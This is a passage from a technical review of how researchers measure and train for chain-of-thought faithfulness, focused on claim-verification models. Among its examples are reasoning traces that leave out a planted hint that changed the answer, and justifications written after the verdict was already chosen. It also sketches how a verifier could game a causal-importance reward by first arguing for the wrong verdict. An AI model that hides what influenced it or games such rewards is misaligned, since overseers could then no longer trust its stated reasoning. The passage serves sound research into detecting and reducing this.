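Lanham and colleagues tried this on eight multiple-choice tasks with a 175-billion-parameter model. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. How much the answers depended on the trace had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet only the algebra answers depended more on the trace.

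If the verdict stays the same after a cut, the model may not be using its trace, or it may be able to do the missing subtraction internally even though it used the written one in the full run.

The other test from 2023 uses a language model to insert a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the model under test continues from there to an answer. In one example, 30% of a people called Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model originally answered 7.2%. After the 24% was changed to 20%, its answer followed the corrupted reasoning: it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose a nearby option, 4.67%.

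With only two verdicts, the tester has to insert a mistake that should reverse the verdict. Changing Harrison's birth year to 1941 makes him 27 when the album came out, so a verifier that follows its trace should switch from "supported" to "refuted". If the claim had been that he was 30, both versions of the trace would lead to "refuted", and an unchanged verdict wouldn't show whether the verifier had followed the trace. The verifier may also correct the mistake as it continues, which the final count doesn't distinguish from ignoring the trace.

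A third kind of intervention forces a wrong verdict. The tester writes "refuted" into the output for a supported claim, lets the model fill in the justification, and checks whether the justification defends or contradicts that verdict. If a model can defend either verdict equally well, its justifications are weak evidence for its verdicts. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) used this test on a claim verifier.

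The planted hint goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), and researchers at Anthropic later used it too. For a verifier, the steps are:

1. The tester asks for a verdict without a hint.
2. The tester asks again and adds a hint that favours the other verdict, such as "I think the answer is 'refuted', but I'm not sure."
3. If the verdict changes to match the hint, the tester checks whether the trace mentions it.

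If a model switches to the hinted verdict and its trace never mentions the hint, the trace has probably left out something that influenced the verdict. The switch could also be chance, because a model's answers vary between attempts. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, took questions that a model had answered wrongly and hinted at the right answer. They collected 185 traces from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that switched its answer without mentioning the hint. When they asked the same questions again without a hint, the model got 59% of them right, so some of the switches would have happened anyway. With only two labels, any random change of verdict lands on the hinted one, so the switching rate needs to be compared with the rate on a second attempt without a hint.

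The hint test checks whether a trace omits the hint, not whether the answer depends on the trace. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) retests traces that fail the hint test using another of Lanham and colleagues' interventions, replacing the whole trace with three dots while leaving the hint in the prompt. If the answer changes, the trace was contributing to it. The retest found hints that influenced the answer through the trace without appearing in it. Similarly, a hint might lead a verifier to dwell on one doubtful detail, and that detail might lead it to "refuted". The verdict would then depend on the trace, but the trace would not reveal why the model had picked that detail.

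### Scoring dependence: causal importance

Counting changed verdicts misses smaller shifts in probability. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn the truncation test into a continuous score called causal importance. Suppose a trace has *T* tokens and ends in verdict *v*. Let pₖ be the probability that the model gives *v* when it has to answer after the first *k* tokens, and p_T the probability after the full trace. The score is

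CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T), with k running from 1 to T.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two probabilities *a* and *b* of the same verdict, it is

JS(a, b) = H((a + b)/2) − ½[H(a) + H(b)], where H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

H is the entropy, which is highest at x = 0.5, where the model is most uncertain. If a = b, the divergence is 0.

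Suppose a verifier gives "supported" a probability of 0.97 throughout the trace and 0.98 at the end. The divergence between 0.97 and 0.98 is 0.0005, so the score is almost zero. Suppose another verifier stays at 0.5 for half the trace, then finds the decisive fact and stays at 0.98. The divergence between 0.5 and 0.98 is 0.18. It applies to half the tokens, so the score is 0.09. More cases show what the score responds to:

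| Probability of the final verdict along the trace | Causal importance |
|---|---|
| 0.97 throughout, 0.98 at the end | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 for the first tenth, then 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 for the first half, then 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 until the last token, then 1 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 until the last token, then 1 | 0.59 |

(These values use natural logarithms. With base 2 they would be 44% higher.)

The score depends on both when the decisive step comes and how decisive it is. A verifier that finds a contradiction in its first sentence and spends the rest of the trace checking other parts of the claim scores only 0.02, although that first sentence settled the verdict. Refuted claims often have traces like this, because one false part is enough to refute the whole claim.

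The maximum score also depends on the number of possible answers. With 20 equally likely options, the right one starts at a probability of 0.05, so the score can reach 0.59. A binary verdict that starts at 0.5 can't score above 0.22 unless the model leans towards the other verdict during its trace. Yu and colleagues preferred tasks with many possible answers, and in one analysis they counted a score below 0.15 as low. A verifier that stayed undecided for four-fifths of its trace and ended at 0.98 would score 0.14, so a cutoff suited to their tasks could misclassify it. Dividing by 0.22 would make scores on two-label tasks easier to interpret.

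Du and colleagues let the model write 50 complete continuations from each point in the trace, rather than forcing an early answer, and count how many reach the original answer. This keeps the model closer to its normal behaviour, but it measures how much each step changes the chance of reaching that answer, rather than whether the model needs to write the steps. A verifier that always writes out the two dates and subtracts them will reach "supported" from almost any starting point, so no single step changes the count much, even if the model could not answer without writing the steps.

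When a small model's "thinking" mode was on, the share of its traces for mathematics problems that had a high probability of success from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. From this, Du and colleagues draw one of their main conclusions, that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before its response began. But the probability at the start is the model's success rate on that problem when it goes on to write a full trace, so a higher rate doesn't show that the model knew the answer before reasoning.

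### Scoring recoverability: sufficiency

The companion score from Yu and colleagues is sufficiency. They remove the answer from the trace wherever it appears word for word, then ask a reader model for the answer twice, once with the question and the trace and once with the trace alone:

SR = 1 if the two readings give the same answer, and 0 otherwise.

Averaging over many traces gives the share that a reader can follow without seeing the question. This measure works well for calculations with numerical answers, but it needs some changes for claim verification.

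For a verifier, the "question" includes the claim. A reader who doesn't know what age was claimed can't reach a verdict from a trace that correctly works out Harrison's age as 25. A fairer test would keep the claim in both readings and withhold only the passage, as DecomposeRL's coverage reward does.

Removing the answer is also harder, because deleting the word "supported" leaves phrases such as "the passage confirms this", which reveal the verdict just as clearly. Devasier therefore masked a longer list of revealing words.

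Finally, two readings can agree by chance. If the trace is useless and the reader guesses evenly between two labels, the readings match half the time. If each reading independently answers "supported" 80% of the time, they match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and if the reader always falls back on "supported", they match every time. The prompt allows the reply "no answer found", which should reduce guessing but may not eliminate it. A useful baseline is the agreement rate when the reader gets a trace for a different claim. Checking that the readings match the verifier's verdict is also useful, because the formula compares them only with each other.

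### A verifier that settles on its verdict early

Devasier's March 2026 study applies several of these interventions to claim verification itself, using LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion language model. LLaDA starts with a row of blanks and fills them in any order, and each word can depend on the words on both sides. A tester can therefore see when the model fills in the verdict, and can hold any part of the output fixed while leaving the rest blank.

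Devasier tested LLaDA on the 500-claim development set of AVeriTeC, with evidence supplied as questions and answers. The model had to produce a verdict and a justification of about 48 tokens. It settled on the verdict within the first few steps and filled in the justification afterwards, regardless of which Devasier asked for first. Accuracy was 86.2% with the verdict requested first and 89.0% with the justification requested first.

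Devasier then prevented the model from filling in the verdict until it had written a set share of the output:

| Share written before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The first quarter consists mostly of formatting, which may be why it did no harm. After that, the model often favoured the right verdict at first, then reversed it as the justification grew. Devasier calls this "refinement drift", in which errors in the justification accumulate and override a correct first judgement.

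In the forced-verdict test, the model justified the correct verdict instead of the forced one in 44% of cases. According to a judge model, 37% of all the justifications contained faulty logic, 13% contained invented facts, and 6% had other problems.

To test whether the verdict depends on the justification, Devasier gave these corrupted justifications back to the model with the words that revealed the verdict masked and only the verdict left to fill in. Accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% for justifications written by AVeriTeC's human annotators. The verdict clearly responds to the justification, though 97.1% is a generous upper limit because the annotators wrote their justifications to explain the correct verdict.

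With corrupted justifications, the model got 17.2% of supported claims and 73.4% of refuted ones right, a balanced accuracy of only 45%. Its overall accuracy was 57.3%, which implies that about 29% of the claims are supported. A verifier that always answers "refuted" would therefore score about 71%. The accuracy of 71.9% under the longest delay is barely higher, so the model may have been drifting towards one default verdict rather than making varied mistakes.

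One of the study's examples also shows that a claim can be accurate without being supported by the given text. The claim is that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed as a Supreme Court justice on 26 October 2020. The evidence confirms the appointment but gives no date. In the corrupted justification, the model invents a date in September and then wrongly answers "refuted". If the only two labels were "supported" and "not supported", the verdict would count as correct because the evidence doesn't establish the October date either, and the invented date would go unnoticed.

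### What carries over to left-to-right models

Most verifiers write from left to right, so they can't fill in a verdict early and revise it. They can still lean towards one early, and truncating the reasoning trace reveals this. Lanham and colleagues tested a left-to-right model that usually gave the same answer to easy science questions with or without a trace. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that answers with and without a trace agreed mostly on questions where the model already strongly favoured one answer.

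The LLaDA results also show that a model can settle on an answer almost immediately and still have it overturned by a bad justification. The same could be true of a left-to-right verifier. If its trace only confirms its initial verdict, truncation changes nothing and causal importance is near zero, yet a corrupted step might still reverse the verdict. Truncation only tests whether the trace changed the verdict in that run, so researchers also need to corrupt the trace to test whether it could have, before concluding that the verdict doesn't depend on the reasoning.

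The loss of accuracy under forced delay is less likely to carry over to a reasoning verifier, because the verifier learns to write its trace first, while the delay made LLaDA depart from its usual order. Of the two left-to-right models in the same study, LLaMA 3.1 did slightly better with the justification first (72.5% against 69.7%). Qwen3-8B did slightly worse (88.0% against 89.5%), but its thinking mode was on, so it could reason before writing either the justification or the verdict.

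In a left-to-right model, the forced-verdict test applies only to explanations that follow the verdict. For a trace that precedes the verdict, the closest equivalent is to put a hint in the prompt.

### How far the measures agree

Different ways of scoring the same intervention agree fairly well, but results from different interventions agree much less. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (October 2026), three scores for each intervention correlated with one another at 0.67 or higher, and two of them ranked outputs almost identically. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared its own measure, which intervenes on a model's internal features, with several others. The rank correlation was about 0.10 with tests that alter the text, 0.25 with a test that makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step, and 0.30 with a test based on the model's internal circuits. This comparison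 covered only one model and one dataset.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to do better on one text-altering test did not reliably improve its results on the others. They left out the hint test because its results depend on how researchers decide whether a trace acknowledges the hint.

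Tests of whether the reasoning produces the verdict also agree poorly with human judgement. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared several tests with expert labels for individual traces, using Cohen's kappa, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On LogiQA, across four models, kappa ranged from −15 to 13 for truncating the reasoning and from 6 to 30 for adding mistakes to it.

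Angdembay and colleagues examined the same benchmark more closely. They used the AUROC, which here is the probability that a test rates a randomly chosen unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Signal that a trace is unfaithful | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Removing steps hardly changes the answer | 0.349 |
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 |
| A judge model finds the trace unfaithful | 0.782 |

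The step-removal test points the wrong way. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can still work out the answer when a step is missing, while one that is rationalising can't. The judge model scored highest, but its score fell from 0.830 on correct answers to 0.679 on wrong ones.

The human labels may not be the better standard. Annotators read the text but can't observe the model's computation, and they probably knew which answers were wrong. In the benchmark's current release, 69% of the traces marked unfaithful end in a wrong answer. A judge model that reads the same text may agree with the annotators because both respond to how convincing the trace looks.

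A better standard would come from cases where the true cause of an answer is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) creates such cases by editing the facts stored in a model. One version stores Berlin as the capital of France, and another stores London. Both answer that Paris is not the capital, but for different reasons, so an explanation that mentions Berlin is unfaithful for the London version. Angdembay and colleagues summarise the results as showing that prominent measures of faithfulness often failed to beat random scores.

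Newer comparisons also give mixed results. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested its measures on two models with an expected ranking, and one measure reversed the expected order. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tested existing methods on five labelled datasets. With a Qwen3 model, balanced accuracy ranged from 51% to 72% for truncation and from 44% to 67% for a judge model. Some of the disagreement may be noise. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, attribute over 80% of the instability in such detectors' results to random variation between runs, which averaging several runs would reduce.

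Most of these comparisons use questions with several possible answers. Chance agreement is higher when a claim has only two possible verdicts. A single faithfulness score for a claim verifier is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the test, its result on a suitable baseline and the result of at least one other kind of intervention.

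## What the training does to the faithfulness of the reasoning

Very little of the evidence comes from claim verification. No published study seems to have tested whether a claim verifier's verdicts depend on its reasoning traces both before and after fine-tuning. The three closest experiments use textual entailment with two labels, yes-or-no questions, and FEVER, though in the FEVER experiment the model writes no reasoning. The rest of the evidence comes from puzzles, mathematics, exam questions and multi-hop questions about supplied documents. Why training changed the traces in those tasks therefore matters more here than the exact figures.

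### Rewarding only the answer

In April 2026, Yu and colleagues measured causal importance (how much the answer depends on the reasoning trace) and sufficiency (whether a reader can recover the answer from the trace) before and after reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded puzzles such as rotating a matrix or solving a small sudoku. Each task had a separate training run of 20,000 examples, with a reward that depended only on the answer.

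In the three-billion-parameter model, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Outcome rewards mostly preserved good reasoning the model already had and seldom created it elsewhere. Tasks that started with high scores tended to end with high scores (rank correlation 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency).

Some traces lost nearly all their content. On a task that involves applying a list of operations to a matrix, accuracy rose while the traces shrank to a restatement of the operations, without the intermediate matrices. On a number puzzle called futoshiki, a small Llama model's trace by the end of training was "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the prompt's description of the format.

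To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer directly. The model trained to reason finished about 5 points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, and 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. The reasoning had stopped influencing the answer mainly on tasks where the model didn't need it. An outcome reward reinforces whatever text accompanies a right answer, so once the model can answer without the reasoning steps, the reward no longer keeps the answer dependent on them.

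Sufficiency and causal importance both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Among tasks with smaller gains, 63% lost sufficiency. Across all 40 tasks, accuracy gains correlated with gains in sufficiency (rank correlation 0.57) but not significantly with gains in causal importance (0.17). A large accuracy gain is therefore better evidence that the traces have become readable than that the model uses them. This pattern varied with model size. Both correlations were significant for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but neither was for the seven-billion-parameter one.

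The 50-point mark is not a strict condition. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

### From forty puzzles to two verdicts

Yu and colleagues preferred tasks with more than two possible answers, and none of their 40 tasks is claim verification. With two equally common labels, a model that guesses scores 50%, so training can raise its accuracy by at most 50 points. Real gains are far smaller, with reinforcement learning for verdict and format adding 3.1 points of macro-F1 to FaithLens and DecomposeRL gaining 2.6 points on its in-domain datasets. If verifiers behave like the puzzle models, gains this small would usually come with a fall in sufficiency.

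The likely cause also applies to verifiers. MiniCheck writes no reasoning but judges many claims as well as reasoning models do, so a reasoning verifier can probably earn much of its reward without relying on its trace. It should need the trace more for claims that take several steps to check. Asking an untrained model to reason helped on CoverBench but not on DecomposeRL's nine easier datasets. Training on multi-step claims like CoverBench's is therefore more likely to keep the verifier using its trace.

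The study gives good reason not to assume that an outcome reward makes a verifier rely on its reasoning, but it doesn't establish that a typical verifier relies on it less after training. A small gain in accuracy doesn't by itself make a trace unimportant, since a verifier may gain little because using its trace had already made it accurate. The cutoff of 0.15 for causal importance is also too strict for a task with two labels.

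### Two repairs

One repair is a little supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and had o3-mini, a stronger model, write out solutions as if for a student. They trained the small model on the reasoning but not on the final answers, then applied the same outcome reward as before:

| Expert traces used first | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
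|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy ended at about 30% without the expert traces and at roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. As few as two examples helped, which suggests that the model could already produce useful steps but rarely did so unprompted.

FaithLens also went through supervised fine-tuning first, which is encouraging, but the content of the traces probably matters. To solve a matrix puzzle, the expert has to write intermediate results that the model can use in the next step. Most of ThinknCheck's training traces only match words in the passage to the claim, which a model can do while reading.

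The other repair adds causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. When the answer and the added term had equal weight, both measures rose and final accuracy stayed about the same. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also scored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained.

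A verifier could exploit a reward for causal importance by arguing for the wrong verdict and then reversing itself. A trace that leaves the model undecided until the last token scores 0.22, but one that first makes it 95% sure of the wrong verdict scores 0.59. Yu and colleagues don't report this behaviour, but anyone who trains a two-label model this way should check for it.

### Fine-tuning on answers and on traces

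In an early study of supervised fine-tuning, *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions, common-sense questions or school mathematics. The models learned mostly from answers, since only the mathematics examples included worked steps. The researchers then applied the truncation test, cutting each model's traces after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps.

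After training on the medical or common-sense answers, the Llama model generally reached the same final answer more often when its reasoning trace was cut short, which suggests that the answer depended less on the steps. The two GPT models barely changed. Lobo and colleagues plot the changes but don't give figures for their size. One of their examples suggests a simple cause. For a patient with a painful eye, the original Llama's reasoning covered his contact lenses, his job and his asthma, while the fine-tuned version's repeated in step after step that he had pain and blurry vision. Shortening such a trace removes no information, so the test result may reflect a lost ability to write out reasoning. In practice, a small classifier trained only on verdicts is a poor source of explanations, which is a narrower lesson than the paper's conclusion about fine-tuning in general.

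Training on reasoning traces chosen for their faithfulness gave mixed results in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). Fine-tuning raised faithfulness on TruthfulQA but lowered accuracy by about 20%. On logic questions, some ways of choosing the traces helped GPT-3.5, while the Llama model ended below the paper's baseline. Training only on correctly answered questions gave a better balance between faithfulness and accuracy.

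Reasoning verifiers usually learn from a stronger model's traces, and 2026 studies of this training mostly measure properties other than faithfulness. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares the same student model before and after it learned from medical reasoning traces, and reports that its answers improved but its reasoning steps became less factually reliable. Factual reliability is different from faithfulness, because a model can rely completely on a false step.

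*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines how well a model's wording reflects its uncertainty. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on two million DeepSeek-R1 traces about mathematics and science expressed their uncertainty less faithfully than the original models. Fact-checkers have asked to see where a tool is unsure, and a verifier that copies its teacher's confident tone would mislead them about this.

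In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), students trained on traces with wrong final answers remained competitive with students trained on traces with right ones. The students had probably learned a way of working more than particular conclusions, so an accuracy gain after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a student has learned to draw its verdict from the facts in its trace.

Model size may matter more than any of these choices. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) concludes that larger models rely more on their reasoning steps, regardless of their training after pretraining. If so, most specialised verifiers will tend to rely less on theirs, because they are small.

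### Information in the model that never reaches the text

A different approach trains the model's internal states, the numbers it computes for each word. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) added a small classifier that reads the average of these states over an explanation and predicts the output of an automatic checker. Training rewards the model for making that prediction possible. They hoped that if the states contained the checker's result, the explanation would also give that result in words.

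With the added training, the states contained the information almost perfectly on a set of short programs, with an average score of 98.6%, compared with 28.6% without it. But the explanations still gave the right running time in only about 18% of cases, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. For example, the model correctly labelled the running time of a selection sort program as growing with the square of the input's length, but wrote that the program "computes the sum of a list with a single pass", which would take time proportional to the length.

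The training data explain much of this failure. Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately paired programs with explanations of other programs, so the model learned to write mismatched explanations. Their experiment can't show that a model trained on accurate explanations would drift away from them, but it does show that the added training couldn't correct inaccurate ones. Multiplying the weight of that training by up to 10,000 changed nothing, because the classifier was already right within the first pass through the data and had no error left to reduce. A reward can make an explanation accurate only if it depends on the explanation's text.

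The FEVER experiment used the same technique without any written reasoning. In a small model trained from scratch, a classifier given the model's states over the claim predicted the right label 98.4% of the time, while one given the states over the evidence did so only 44.0% of the time. Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that the model relied on the claim's wording instead of the evidence.

The paper's test contradicts this. When the evidence changed and the claim stayed fixed, the classifier on the claim's states switched to the new label 96.0% of the time, which it could not have done from the claim's wording alone. The order of the text is a simpler explanation. If the evidence comes first, as the paper's description suggests, the states over the claim already include what the model read in the evidence, whereas the model produces the states over the evidence before it has seen the claim,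 so they can't contain a verdict on it.

On that interpretation, the model already contained the verdict when it finished reading the claim, before a reasoning verifier would write its first word. The figures call for caution, because pretrained GPT-2 reached only about 84% on the same data, and a smaller model without pretraining should not do so much better unless the data contain an unintended clue.

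### Training for four kinds of faithfulness

Several methods reward the trace directly, but they use "faithfulness" for different properties. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, train a model so that replacing a step changes its answer. *FaithRL* rewards steps that the supplied evidence supports. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward traces that let a reader predict how the model would answer a changed question. Together with Yu and colleagues' added rewards, they cover four properties:

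| Training | What improves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-importance reward, LIFT | The answer depends on the trace | The steps can be false |
| Sufficiency reward | A reader can recover the answer | The model may not need the trace |
| FaithRL | The evidence supports the steps | The model may not need the trace |
| Counterfactual simulation training | The trace discloses what swayed the answer | Influences outside the training may stay hidden |

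**LIFT.** The method replaces one step of a trace with an irrelevant fact from a similar field, rewritten in the same style, and lets the model continue from there. The step's score is

s = log P(a | q, r) − log P(a | q, r′),

where *q* is the question, *a* the original answer, *r* the original trace and *r*′ the altered one. A score of *s* means that the original answer has become e^s times less likely. LIFT then fine-tunes the model on altered traces with scores between 0.5 and 8, counting only the text after the replaced step so that the model doesn't learn to write irrelevant facts.

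One of the three tests, StrategyQA, has yes-or-no answers, which makes it the closest to claim verification. Each cell gives the result for a model fine-tuned only on answers, followed by the result after LIFT:

| Model | Score for replacing a step | Score for cutting the trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.07 → 0.72 | 0.21 → 0.64 | 77% → 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.09 → 0.45 | 0.15 → 0.35 | 87% → 91% |
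| Qwen3-4B | 0.03 → 0.58 | 0.15 → 0.48 | 87% → 86% |

The answer-trained models scored only 0.03 to 0.09 on these questions, so they hardly used their reasoning steps. A model that goes from certainty to an even guess between two answers scores 0.69. The same answer-trained models scored between 0.58 and 1.16 on school mathematics, partly because one number among many can become far less likely than one of two options, but 0.03 to 0.09 is low even for questions with two options.

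In one example, the model is told that happy hardcore is energetic dance music and that funerals are sombre, then asked whether playing it at a funeral would be unusual. The prompt contains the facts and the answer is yes or no, much as when a model checks a claim against a passage. The original Qwen3-4B wrote four sensible steps, and replacing any of them left the answer's probability unchanged. After LIFT, replacing a step made the answer about 20 times less likely.

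A verifier probably should not depend on its trace in this way. If someone replaces Harrison's birth date in a trace with a fact about another musician, a careful verifier should go back to the passage, find the right date and still answer "supported". LIFT would give that recovery a low score. As long as the passage remains available, the more a verifier's answer depends on the trace, the less it resists errors in the trace.

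The results show the same tradeoff between faithfulness and accuracy. LIFT adds the correct answer to many of the altered traces, which helps preserve accuracy but also teaches the model to answer correctly after faulty reasoning. Without that supervision, Qwen3-8B's faithfulness score on StrategyQA rose from 0.45 to 1.02, but its accuracy fell from 91% to 60%. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy with the standard settings, but Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 50% to 41%, and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

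**FaithRL** changes how GRPO assigns credit within an output. A judge model checks each step against the documents needed for the question. Training reinforces only the supported steps when the output scores above its group's average, and discourages only the unsupported steps when it scores below. A trace that finds both of Harrison's dates but subtracts them wrongly would keep the credit for finding the dates, which it would lose under plain GRPO.

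The reward also allows for "I don't know". If a model starts with a share *x* of right answers and a share *y* of wrong ones, the reward is *y* for a right answer, −*x* for a wrong one, and 0 for refusing an answerable question. Qwen2.5-7B started at 59% right and 16% wrong on MuSiQue-Full, the multi-hop training set. Answering then has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the model's chance of being right is above 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.16), or about 79%. For a three-label verifier, a similar rule would discourage guessing when the passage doesn't settle the claim.

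During training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary GRPO produced no meaningful improvement. This rise is unsurprising because the training rewards supported steps. School mathematics provides better evidence because the model had not trained on it. In correctly answered problems, 68.3% of the steps were supported, compared with 52.3% after GRPO. Neither figure measures whether the model used the steps to reach its answer. A model that had already chosen its answer could earn full credit by listing relevant facts from the documents.

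**Counterfactual simulation training.** Hase and Potts build on the planted-hint test:

1. They add a cue to a problem, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is no, and run the model with and without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the trace and answer from the run with the cue and predicts the answer without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its trace to state what influenced it, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator predict correctly.
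4. Training makes the successful trace more probable and the failed one less probable.

The test used SNLI, an entailment dataset, with two options: the second sentence follows from the first, or it doesn't. Of the available tests that compare models before and after training, this is the closest to two-label verification. When a cue had changed the answer of gpt-oss-120b, the simulator detected this from the trace in 12% of cases before training and 87% afterwards. The simulator wrongly reported an influence in fewer than 3% of the other cases, so the model hadn't just learned to say every time that a cue had influenced it.

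The model may still follow the cue. In one example, it reasons that eating a husband's doughnut without asking was wrong, then writes that it will "adjust" its response to match the user's opinion, and answers that eating it was fine. A verifier that ignored the user's opinion would be better for a fact-checker, but the opinion's influence is easier to detect when the written reasoning discloses it.

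The gains were much smaller without a planted cue. When the simulator predicted the model's answers to related entailment problems, reading the trace improved its accuracy by 1.5 points before training and 2.4 points afterwards. Training on cues also didn't carry over to these problems. On a different dataset, a larger Qwen model learned to disclose cues in favour of an answer but hardly improved at disclosing cues against one. A verifier's most likely shortcut is to rely on word overlap between the claim and the passage, which can't be deleted from a prompt the way a user's remark can. Applying the method to word overlap would require pairs of claims with the same meaning but different wording.

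Some evidence suggests that the gains carry over to tests that the training didn't use. LIFT's gains extended to tests that cut the trace, which it never trained for. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. A model trained for faithfulness followed the hints about as often as one trained only for right answers, but its traces kept acknowledging them, while the other model's traces tended to stop doing so.

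Liu and colleagues trained models to make each reasoning step depend more on the earlier steps it appears to follow from, and this did not lower accuracy. They also found that answers which drew on more than the stated reasoning tended to have higher uncertainty, so an uncertain verdict may deserve a closer look even when its reasoning reads well.

### How much a structured trace can hide

Sub-claims, statuses and citations make it harder for a verifier to write an unfaithful trace. Suppose a verifier judges claims by word overlap and receives the false claim that George Harrison was 26 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Almost every word matches the passage, so the verifier favours "supported". In STRIVE's layout, it can reach that verdict only by misstating a date or miscalculating his age, and a reader can find the error by checking the cited evidence.

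If the claim is instead that he was 25, the same shortcut gives the right verdict, and the model can fill in every block truthfully. Citations expose the shortcut only when it leads to a wrong verdict. A newsroom that audits correct verdicts could find every trace sound, conclude that the verifier does the arithmetic, and stop checking before a claim with the wrong age comes up.

A model is more likely to choose a verdict first and explain it afterwards when there are only two verdicts. It can't easily guess the result of a long calculation in advance, but it can lean towards "supported" after one reading and be right most of the time. The answer-trained models' low scores on StrategyQA fit this account, as does LLaDA's tendency to settle on a verdict within its first few steps. Structured traces are worth using because they make a verifier's mistakes easier to find. They protect much less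 against explanations written after the verdict is chosen, because most correct verdicts have a truthful explanation available, even if the model didn't use it to reach the verdict.

Hiding the passage from the model when it gives its verdict is one way to strengthen that protection. Ananthula and Kumarappan describe this restriction for Go, where the part of the model that states the result can read the explanation but not the board. A verifier built this way would have to take its verdict from what it had written. It could still lean toward a verdict while writing and quote only the evidence that supports it, so the passage would need to be checked for facts the trace left out.

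## Judging the finished verifier

A verifier that takes shortcuts can still write sound reasoning, so anyone choosing one has to test its verdicts and its traces separately. A thorough evaluation takes these steps in order:

1. Choose test claims from sources that contributed nothing to the training data.
2. Report balanced accuracy for each dataset before averaging.
3. Train a verdict-only model on the same claims, starting from the same base model, and compare the two.
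4. Correct the test labels, or at least have people check the claims on which strong models disagree with them.
5. Calculate confidence intervals for the differences between models.
6. Measure the cost per claim.
7. Cut traces short and corrupt single steps to test whether the verdicts depend on them.

The first step comes first because a contaminated test set, as LLM-AggreFact is for ThinknCheck and DecomposeRL, spoils every later comparison.

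### What an average hides

*DecomposeRL* compares its trained reasoner with the seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, which writes no reasoning. MiniCheck wins on LLM-AggreFact and loses on the average of nine other datasets. The separate balanced accuracies, in per cent, show where the difference comes from:

| Dataset | MiniCheck | Untrained Qwen, verdict only | DecomposeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
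| ClaimDecomp | 77.5 | 94.9 | 98.6 |
| PubHealth | 76.3 | 84.2 | 87.5 |
| Ex-FEVER | 82.9 | 82.7 | 87.6 |
| FEVER | 69.9 | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| FEVEROUS | 89.2 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| FoolMeTwice | 84.5 | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| HoVer | 73.8 | 71.0 | 76.4 |
| PubMedClaim | 83.0 | 84.1 | 85.5 |
| WiCE | 87.2 | 83.2 | 86.5 |
| Average of the nine | 80.5 | 83.7 | 86.3 |
| LLM-AggreFact | 80.3 | 74.9 | 77.0 |

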